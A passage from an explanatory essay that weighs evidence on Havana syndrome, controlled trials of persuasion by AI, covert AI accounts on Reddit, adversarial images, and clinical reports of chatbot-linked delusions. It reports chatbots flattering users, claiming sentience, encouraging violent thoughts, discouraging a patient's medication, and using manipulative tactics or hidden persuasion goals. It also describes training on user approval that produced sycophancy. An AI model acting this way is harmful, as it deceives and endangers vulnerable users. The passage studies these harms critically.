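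Gabbard recalled both assessments on 11 June, shortly before she was due to leave office. An ODNI official told The Washington Times that she did so because she had found that the analysts left out intelligence that didn't fit their conclusions, misdescribed their sources and suppressed alternative analyses. She also found that they had relied on "an ethically flawed medical study" and had limited intelligence collection to protect a position "which relied on the absence of evidence".

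Crawford was harsher, calling the assessments "fraudulent, and manufactured" in the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairman Crawford Statement on Director Gabbard's Recall* (2026).

Some of these charges are hard to judge from outside. The public summaries included the dissents, gaps and ways the majority might be wrong, which suggests the analysts weren't hiding every alternative. But the summaries are a few pages long, and any intelligence the analysts left out is still secret. The complaint about the medical study has some basis, because some participants in the NIH research felt pressured to take part. The most serious charge is that officials stopped investigating.

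None of the published reasons for the withdrawal is a finding that a foreign state attacked anyone. Gabbard ordered further work, and Lillis reported in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’* that analysts still strongly disagreed. The withdrawal leaves the cause of the illnesses open, just as a court that throws out an acquittal because the police hid evidence has not found the defendant guilty.

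In July the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, renamed its Anomalous Health Incidents team the Directed Energy Bio-Effects Cross-Functional Team. It announced the change along with its first payments to affected staff under the HAVANA Act, which totaled nearly $3 million. The new name suggests a cause that the old one left open, but the change doesn't show that officials have learned anything new. The payments don't show that officials have accepted that cause either, because Biden's officials also considered the injuries real and deserving of compensation while doubting that Russia had caused them.

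On 8 December 2026, CBS News reported that a House committee had accused the intelligence agencies of a yearslong effort to downplay cases. In a 2024 report, the House Intelligence Committee had called it "increasingly likely" that a foreign adversary was behind "some portion" of the incidents. Crawford does not think every case was an attack. He told the Washington Examiner in 2024 that some people in the field had used the syndrome to get out of postings they disliked.

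### Reasons to close the question early

A former CIA officer who joined the agency's investigation in 2021 told *60 Minutes* he heard early on that the job was to "bring down the temperature". Officers were cutting their postings short and families were going home, so the agency had a practical reason to calm people. He also thought that blaming Russia would have meant accusing it of an act of war, which the government would then have had to respond to. Relman thought the CIA's experts, who had told his panel years earlier that microwaves could not cause such effects, had come to value consistency over objectivity.

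These accounts are believable, but they come from people who were unhappy with the outcome, and the officer resigned over it. Burns also seems unlikely to have wanted to suppress the question. He became CIA director expecting to find that Russia was responsible, ordered a broad investigation, and changed his mind gradually as his analysts kept finding no link.

The accusers have interests too. Patients want the government to acknowledge what happened to them, and Gabbard was criticising the work of a rival administration. In WXXI News' *'The Havana Syndrome' authors detail mysterious attacks on U.S. diplomats and spies* (2026), Michael Rey and Oriana Zill de Granados, who produced the *60 Minutes* reports, discuss their new book, which argues that the attacks were real and that parts of the government covered them up. The book and the broadcasts share reporters and sources, so they are not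 independent confirmations.

A motive to close the question early does not make the answer wrong, but it can weaken an argument that depends on finding nothing, because a search cut short is more likely to miss an attack. Suppose an analyst starts at even odds that a foreign state attacked someone. If a search would find a real attack 90 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 9 per cent, well within the "very unlikely" range, which ends at 20 per cent. If officials cut the search short, so that it would find a real attack only 25 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 43 per cent. The search must have at least a 75 per cent chance of finding a real attack for an empty result to bring the probability down to 20 per cent.

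The dispute is therefore largely about how hard the agencies looked. *60 Minutes* reported that the CIA's investigation essentially ended in 2022, while the 2025 update refers to intelligence gathered since March 2023. Where investigators had full information and found nothing, that is still evidence against an attack there, but it provides little evidence about an incident in a hotel room that nobody examined.

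On the public evidence, the purchased device makes it more believable that somebody could have carried out a few attacks, and Gabbard's charges make the old negative finding less reliable. Neither connects a weapon to a victim. An outside reader has reason to consider attacks in a small number of cases more likely than most of the agencies did, but no good reason to call them established.

Anyone listing false alarms in 2024 might well have included Havana syndrome, and could have cited the American and Canadian governments in support. That year Canada's foreign ministry reported that the incidents "were not the result of a malicious act of a foreign actor". The ministry cited the American assessment of 2023, which had called foreign responsibility "very unlikely", but stated its own conclusion as a flat denial. It had also consulted its own task force and outside experts, but its conclusion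 was not independent of the American assessment, whose withdrawal therefore weakens it.

Vicary's popcorn claim is a much safer entry on such a list, because anyone with a projector and a cinema can repeat the test. The case for or against an attack in Havana depends on intelligence that only a few officials can read, and those officials have now disavowed their own agencies' interpretation of it. The syndrome should therefore count as an undecided disruption claim. Publishing the results of the animal tests could show whether such a weapon works, but someone would still have to show that one was near a victim at the right time.

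## Controlled experiments on persuasion by AI

Anyone with a chatbot and some volunteers can measure whether the chatbot changes people's minds, whereas outsiders cannot examine the device that American agents bought in 2024. Researchers have run such trials with more than 100,000 participants. They registered their plans for most of the large trials beforehand, so they could not choose a favorable analysis after seeing the results.

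### How a persuasion trial works

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand used a design that later experiments followed. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and to give their reasons. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, argued against those reasons over three rounds of messages. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop was still there two months later.

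In the standard design, a participant first rates her agreement with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns her to a chatbot that argues for the statement or to a control, such as a chat about something unrelated. Afterwards she rates the statement again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. Reconsidering a hurried first answer would change ratings equally in both groups, so it wouldn't affect this difference. Some researchers also contact participants again weeks or months later.

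An average shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved ten points, or that one person in five moved fifty and the rest didn't move. Its practical importance also depends on where people started. A voter who goes from 45 to 55 has changed sides, while one who goes from 10 to 20 holds the same view less strongly.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) shows how a shift on an opinion scale can translate into votes. One conversation about a universal basic income (a regular payment to everybody) moved people by 0.49 on a five-point scale, or about 12 points on a scale of 100. When the researchers turned one of their questions into a yes-or-no vote, 21 more people in 100 took the AI's side than in the control group. But few Americans have firm views on basic income. The same average shift would change fewer votes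 in a presidential election, where most people are near the ends of the scale.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of trials, with 76,977 British participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to GPT-4o moved people's views by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for a 200-word message from the same model.

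Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. The later training that shapes how a model responds could matter more, as two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would be most persuasive, and sent only that one. This raised a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o, but added less than a point to the commercial models.

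The instructions given to models also affected how persuasive they were. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Two techniques used by human campaigners did worse than that basic instruction to persuade: reframing an issue in terms of the listener's morals, and drawing people out about their own experiences. Across strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

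Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 per cent of all the claims as accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the figure was only 62 per cent when it was told to use facts, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because telling a model to invent evidence made it no more persuasive. Models apparently make more inaccurate claims when they have to make more claims overall.

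Cambridge Analytica's sales pitch was based on tailoring messages to each person, and many fears about AI are based on the same idea. Hackenburg and colleagues tested it by giving models each participant's opinion and reasons, and in some versions their age, gender and politics. Personalization increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method increased it by more than 1 point.

A smaller trial found a much larger benefit. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold ten-minute debates with GPT-4 or with each other. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts raised the odds of a participant agreeing more with the opponent by 81.2 per cent, compared with a human opponent who lacked them. So, leaving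 out ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive in

1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 64.4 per cent of comparisons

Without the facts, its advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. Human debaters gained nothing from having them.

The 81.2 per cent is imprecise, since the data were compatible with anything from 26 to 161 per cent. Participants gave their ratings straight after the debate, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, which fits the larger trials better. Salvi and colleagues may have got a different result because they limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage. It could not give many facts, so choosing the right argument may have mattered more.

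### Voters, quiz players and champion debaters

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested AI persuasion on voters in real elections. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that the Americans' views shifted by nearly four points out of 100 after about six minutes. In Canada and Poland, people who had opposed the model's candidate moved about ten points toward that candidate. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

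These results look very different from Kalla and Broockman's finding that the average campaign contact has no effect on votes in general elections. But the field experiments they combined counted everyone a campaign tried to reach, including people who threw the leaflet away, whereas Lin and colleagues measured people who had agreed to discuss politics with an AI.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid volunteers for correct answers in a ten-question quiz, while a persuader tried to steer them towards an answer that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5 per cent of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9 per cent when it was a person.

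The gap was widest when the persuader promoted a wrong answer, which quiz takers chose 45.7 per cent of the time with Claude and 35.4 per cent with humans. Both figures include people who would have made the same mistake unaided. Claude's influence weakened during the quiz, while the humans' did not. Quiz takers who had caught a persuader in a confident error had good reason to doubt its later claims.

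*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments behind Clark's statement that AI can decisively out-persuade humans. The researchers recruited more skilled persuaders than random volunteers, including the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the policies they thought they could argue best, researched them for about eight paid hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

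| Persuader | Average shift compared with a neutral chat (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random volunteers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI | About 13 |

Coaching, in which debaters studied their own transcripts and saw what the AI would have said in their place, narrowed the gap slightly. Slowing the AI down closed it. The AI normally wrote 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to a debater's pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage therefore seems to come largely from volume. Readers were also poor at noticing inaccurate claims, and whether they felt lied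 to had almost no relation to whether a persuader's claims were accurate.

Among people who began by opposing the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. That is closer to the success rate a claim of mind control requires than anything Vicary or the CIA could document, but it is still some way short of control. Some of these people would have changed their minds anyway, and skilled debaters had chosen the policies because they were easy to argue for. Changing sides had no consequences for the participants, who could read every argument and reject it.

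Most of the change also disappeared. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A lasting change of two points from one short chat is still remarkable. It is also evidence that participants were not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few people would keep pretending for months.

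### Signatures, money and manipulation

People who report a change of opinion on a slider may not be willing to act on it. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to visit another website and enter their name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

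The fact-based version of the AI changed opinions most and increased signatures least, though it still raised signing by 16 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did, so much of the effect on behaviour came from getting sympathisers to act on views they already held. That would be useful to a campaign, but it is very different from making people act against their will.

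The AI also beat professionals at raising money. In the trials against human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence. When participants could donate again four and a half months later, the researchers could detect neither effect.

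All these chatbots mostly argued their case. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether underhand methods would work better. The 10,101 participants, in Britain, the United States and India, had to make choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. One group read cards that favoured one option. Another talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. The last group talked to the same model, with the same kind of goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.

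In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model was instructed to manipulate, and 8.8 per cent did when it was given only the goal. Yet the model instructed to manipulate usually changed no more minds than the one given only the goal. Both versions outperformed the cards on most measures for policy and investments. For supplements, only the manipulative version reversed more opinions than the cards did, and neither version got people to spend more.

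Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, and disparaging outsiders was associated with more. Akbulut and colleagues did not assign these tactics individually, so the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting. The trial also provides little evidence about serious manipulation, because the supplements were imaginary and participants could lose only a small bonus. The researchers had to keep the stakes low because it would have been unethical to set out to do real harm.

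### Persuaders in disguise

Participants in most of these trials knew that the AI might try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes of the election experiments. This matters because suspicion weakens persuasion. In Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short warning before the conversation gave people some protection. DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that a chatbot changed fewer minds when people thought it was politically biased. A hidden persuader might therefore do better than these trials suggest.

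Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's views on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users state an opinion and invite others to change it. From November 2024 to March 2025, their AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without the forum's users being told. Users award a "delta" to a reply that has changed their view, and the researchers counted deltas. For some comments, another model first guessed the age, sex and politics of the person it was replying to from their earlier posts. Some of the accounts used invented identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor.

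A draft paper reported that the AI comments won deltas three to six times as often as human ones. The forum's moderators exposed the test in April 2025, and after the outcry the researchers decided not to publish. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a paper on the tactics the accounts used, cites the draft only as an anonymous abstract that circulated through the website Retraction Watch.

The Zurich test was more realistic than paid trials because the people who awarded deltas did not know they were in an experiment. But its design makes the headline figure hard to interpret. The researchers used randomisation to compare versions of the AI with one another, but their human figure came from whatever other users happened to post, including hasty replies. People go to this forum to have their views challenged, and can award a delta for a minor concession. Nobody asked them later whether the change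 had lasted. Because the AI used invented identities, a poster may also have been persuaded by a supposed survivor's testimony rather than by the argument. Even so, more than four in five of the most successful version's comments failed to win a delta.

Velez and colleagues ran a better-controlled test, with consent. They built a chatbot app on commercial models, and 3,160 American voters entered the experiment after using it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view on basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others used the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

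Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers), and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On the yes-or-no question, hidden persuasion moved 1 person in 100, which could easily have been chance, and the open conversation moved 21 in 100.

The hidden persuader had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. When the subject came up, the app typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But people whose habits gave it more opportunities were no more persuaded than the rest. Some users also noticed something, as on average users rated the app as slightly more biased and were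 less willing to recommend it.

The tenfold gap partly reflects timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, but they measured the effect of many hidden remarks weeks later. Among users who had given the chatbot an opening in the last day, the effect of the hidden remarks was about 0.10. That figure is only suggestive, because the researchers had not planned the comparison and the users selected themselves by what they talked about.

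A company might have more influence if it trained its model to persuade or had it raise the subject every day, although both would be easier for outsiders to detect. The trial is good evidence that one discreet instruction has little effect in eight weeks, but it is a weak test of Amodei's warning, which concerned stronger models and longer exposure.

### Pictures that fool machines

People can inspect the arguments a chatbot gives them. The word "hacking" would better fit an image that swayed people through changes they took for random noise. Such changes can fool computers. Software that recognises objects gives each picture a probability of being a cat, a truck and so on. An attacker can calculate which tiny adjustments to the pixels will raise the probability of a wrong answer, until the software confidently labels a picture as a clock even though people still see an elephant.

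Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether such adjustments affect people. They showed volunteers two copies of one picture, such as an omelette, with one copy altered to look more like a cat to the software and the other more like a truck. Volunteers could take as long as they liked to say which was more cat-like. With the smallest alteration, which changed no pixel by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, volunteers chose the same copy as the software 52 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A different recognition program, not used to make the alterations, chose that copy 85.3 per cent of the time.

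The effect on people was real, since it appeared in several experiments and grew with the size of the alteration. It is about as small as the effect of subliminal messages on choices, and it appeared only because neither answer was right. When volunteers had to name the object in an altered picture, they made few mistakes. An earlier critique, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people's agreement with machines on adversarial pictures fell almost to chance under careful controls. Many of its pictures were of other kinds, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

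Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo got a much stronger effect in *Strong and precise modulation of human percepts via robustified ANNs* (2023). They used software trained to resist these tricks, whose weaknesses are more like ours, to make fairly small changes to pictures. The changes often led people to report a different object, including one the researchers had chosen in advance. This is a kind of control over what a picture looks like, which painters and camouflage designers also have. Veerabadran and colleagues raised the possibility that an altered photograph could make a politician seem more trustworthy, but they did not test it, and everything else a voter knew would still affect their judgment.

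### What paid volunteers cannot reveal

The trials are strong evidence for an influence claim. A present-day chatbot can shift the average opinion of people who talk to it and get more of them to sign petitions or donate. In writing, it can do both better than skilled humans. None of the trials tested a control claim, because no researcher chose a particular person beforehand and tried to make her believe or do something she was determined to refuse. Yudkowsky's box games came closer to testing one, but they are much weaker evidence.

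The volunteers were paid to read hundreds of words on subjects they had not chosen, which few people do for pleasure. If only 1 voter in 20 would start such a conversation unpaid, a 10-point effect among those who talk becomes half a point across the electorate. Real campaigns also have opponents, who can use chatbots of their own.

In other respects the trials may understate the danger. Most volunteers talked to a chatbot once, for about ten minutes, and had no reason to trust it or depend on it. Someone who has confided in the same chatbot every night for a year is in a different position, and no trial has created that kind of relationship in order to change people's beliefs.

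Averages can also hide rare but severe harm. Suppose that long conversations with a chatbot badly derange 1 user in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 people would have about a 74 per cent chance (0.9999 to the power of 3,000) of including nobody who was affected. If it did include one, that person would barely change the average. Among 100 million users, 10,000 would be affected, and researchers would first learn of them from families, doctors and courts.

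## Reports of harm from people who use AI chatbots

In 2025, newspapers began to describe people who, after days or weeks of talking to a chatbot, believed it was conscious or that they had made a historic discovery. Some went to hospital, and some died. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI harmed them, had documented almost 300 such cases by early 2026, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). The paper also reports at least 14 linked deaths and five wrongful death lawsuits.

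The press calls these cases "AI psychosis", but *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, points out that this is not an established diagnosis. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can include hallucinations and disordered thinking. The chatbot reports mostly describe delusions, which are beliefs a person holds regardless of the evidence. Others describe dependence on the chatbot, suicide, or mania, in which a person is elated and restless and barely sleeps.

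*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes the legal response to reports of harm. The press had widely covered the suicides of two American teenagers, Sewell Setzer III, who was 14 and used Character.ai, and Adam Raine, who was 16 and used ChatGPT. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI alleging addiction, delusions and suicide. A month later, 42 state attorneys general demanded safeguards from chatbot makers. A complaint gives only one side's account, and lawyers choose cases they think they can win, so the lawsuits are little help in estimating how common the harm is.

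### Two patients who shared their conversations

A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history came to a London emergency department after a week of racing thoughts, having slept about five hours in six nights. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) reports that his symptoms began after an event where he took psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He believed his brain was now perfect and that scientists should study it. He had spent much of the week talking to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and later gave his doctors the transcript.

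The chatbot gave him some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it also wrote, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." When he asked what mania was, it replied that manic people usually lose insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". It discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that the hospital had prescribed, and he refused it, citing the chatbot's advice. Doctors detained him, and he recovered over the following weeks. He called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis".

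Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause. His recovery doesn't show which cause was responsible, because he stopped taking drugs, slept, received treatment and lost access to ChatGPT at about the same time. The strongest evidence that the chatbot influenced him is his refusal of the medicine, since he gave its advice as a reason and the advice is in the transcript. But manic patients often refuse medicine without any advice from a chatbot, and he stopped taking the same medicine again weeks later, after his care plan had restricted his use of ChatGPT.

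*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional, Ms. A, who had a history of depression and anxiety but had never been psychotic. She was taking a prescribed stimulant and had gone 36 hours without proper sleep when she started using GPT-4o. She asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. It warned her it could not replace him. She kept pressing it through another sleepless night, and it told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced she could communicate with her brother.

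Pierre told Live Science, in *Diagnostic dilemma*, that the idea arose only during that night of chatbot use. The timing suggests that the chatbot contributed, but she may have brought part of the idea with her, because she was already asking about a version of her brother that she was "supposed to find". She recovered within a week on medication. Three months later, after she had stopped the medication, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep while travelling, the delusion came back. She was then using the newer GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues think the second delusion arose largely without its encouragement. Her relapse suggests that the chatbot's agreement was not essential to the illness, though in the earlier logs it did help to build the belief.

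### How a conversation may feed a delusion

Psychiatrists have proposed similar explanations for many of these cases. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such cases arise when the user's vulnerabilities and habits combine with the chatbot's tendency to agree and to make things up.

The process starts when someone who is already unsteady, perhaps because of grief, loneliness, drugs or the onset of a psychotic illness, puts a half-formed idea to a chatbot. A chatbot trained to please may agree and elaborate, supplying a theory and a plan of action, where a friend might look worried or change the subject. ChatGPT, for example, gave the London patient branding advice for his revelations.

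*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* uses a mathematical model to argue that agreement can mislead even a careful reasoner. Suppose a man thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that he has found a flaw in modern physics, and that a chatbot is three times as likely to agree with him if he is right as if he is wrong. Each time it agrees, he triples his odds. After five agreements, his odds have gone from 1 to 99 to 243 to 99, a probability of about 71 per cent. His arithmetic is correct, but if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not he was right, its agreement was not evidence, and he should have kept his estimate at 1 per cent.

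Long use makes this worse. A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so it can later present an earlier speculation as established fact, and memory features can carry that speculation into new conversations. Chatbots are also available all night. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users drifting towards delusion over days or weeks, often losing sleep and withdrawing from other people. Lost sleep can itself trigger mania, so talking all night is risky whatever the chatbot writes.

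Eventually the user may stop listening to anyone who disagrees. The London patient recalled ignoring his family, friends and doctors. But withdrawal is also a common early symptom of psychosis. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already withdrawn when doctors diagnosed psychosis. After the diagnosis, his use of online media grew until he spent most evenings alone with a chatbot.

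The largest collection of transcripts fits this account but can't confirm it. Moore and colleagues obtained 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people, labelled them with an AI model and checked a sample by hand. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of flattery or excessive agreement, and in 21 per cent the chatbot presented itself as sentient. In about one in three of the cases where a user admitted to thoughts of violence, the chatbot's reply encouraged them. One user fell in love with a chatbot, came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while exchanging messages with it.

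Moore and colleagues had no ordinary conversations to compare with these, so the figures do not show how much more flattery these users received than anyone else. The users or their families had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Declarations of love and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. These messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached to the chatbot may have talked for longer.

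### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company accidentally made a chatbot too agreeable. During one stage of training, a model writes responses, and OpenAI scores them on measures such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. It then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

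The update passed its tests, and the small number of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreement and released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

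A company has little reason to invent such an embarrassing mistake, so its account is good evidence that training on users' approval can produce a chatbot that flatters them, and that ordinary testing can miss the problem. It doesn't show that anyone became ill. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) calls the agreeable period an unintended natural experiment, because some people with new spiritual beliefs about AI say their outlook changed during it. But nobody has measured whether the number of cases rose.

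The agreeable behaviour continued after the withdrawal. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), research assistants graded conversations in which GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and reinforced delusions. GPT-5 mostly calmed the conversations down, although it sometimes seemed to endorse a conspiracy theory briefly before correcting it. Clinicians working with OpenAI found that an updated GPT-5 gave 39 per cent fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. However, Elaine Shen and colleagues judged every version of ChatGPT they tested unacceptable by clinical standards, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations*.

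### Counting users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the percentages of users who showed possible signs of a crisis in a given week. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Based on that figure, the percentages convert to people as follows.

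| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show more than one sign. OpenAI also warns that its system flags some people by mistake, and when a condition is this rare, even a low error rate can greatly inflate the count. If the system wrongly flagged only 1 in 2,000 healthy users for psychosis or mania, it would produce about 400,000 false alarms, most of the 560,000. The system also misses people who never mention their symptoms to ChatGPT.

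Even if all 560,000 people were ill, that would not mean ChatGPT had made them ill. Schizophrenia affects roughly 1 person in 300 worldwide. At that rate, a group of 800 million people would include about 2.7 million with schizophrenia, before counting anyone with bipolar disorder. Most of them would not show obvious signs in a chat in any one week, but if a fifth did, that would account for OpenAI's figure.

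New cases are a closer comparison. About 100,000 adolescents and young adults in the United States have a first psychotic episode each year, according to NIH's *Development and validation of an electronic health record prediction tool* (2020). That is about 3 per 10,000 people in the country. At the same rate, 800 million users would have about 235,000 first episodes a year, or 4,500 a week, even if chatbots were harmless. Many of them would have been using a chatbot around the time they fell ill. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* reports that 22 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 21, the peak years for the onset of psychosis, ask AI for mental health advice.

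These comparisons don't rule out harm from ChatGPT either. If it had made 1 user in 10,000 mentally ill, that would be 80,000 people, who could easily go unnoticed among the 560,000. To detect such an effect, researchers would need to know how many of the same people would have fallen ill without ChatGPT.

### What hospital records add

The newest clinical figures come from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients from December 2022 to April 2026 for *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They found 28 patients (0.013 per cent) whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these cases and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in 3.

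Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients who had used AI harmlessly. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, said in *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) that people at this stage are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. Doctors may also question new patients more thoroughly than those they have treated for years, which would lead them to record chatbot use more often in first episodes.

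Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that people with psychosis have built the technology of the day into their delusions for more than a century. A 1919 psychiatric paper described a patient's belief in an "influencing machine" with invisible wires. A delusion about ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT caused it.

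Bergson and colleagues' rate of 0.013 per cent is not comparable with OpenAI's estimates, although they write that it "converges with" them, because they counted patients over more than three years and OpenAI counted users in one week. Of their 28 cases, 24 dated from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. A harmful model could explain this, but chatbots were also gaining users and doctors were starting to hear about AI psychosis. The true number of cases is probably higher than 28, since doctors do not routinely ask about chatbots and write down the answer.

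Aarhus University's *New research* reports that researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use may have harmed them, including 11 with delusions. They also found 32 who seemed to be using chatbots constructively, for example to relieve loneliness. The team's leader, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to them. His warning deserves some credit because it came before the wave of reports, but finding patients who may have been harmed does not show that they would have been well without a chatbot.

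### The spiral believers

In September 2025 Adele Lopez published *The Rise of Parasitic AI* on the online forum LessWrong. She had looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts to find out what chatbots were doing with users who had become psychotic. Instead she found a larger group, most of them not psychotic, who said they had "awakened" a character inside their chatbot. They posted the character's manifestos, in which spirals, recursion and machine consciousness were recurring themes. Many also shared "seeds", short prompts meant to call up a similar character in someone else's chatbot.

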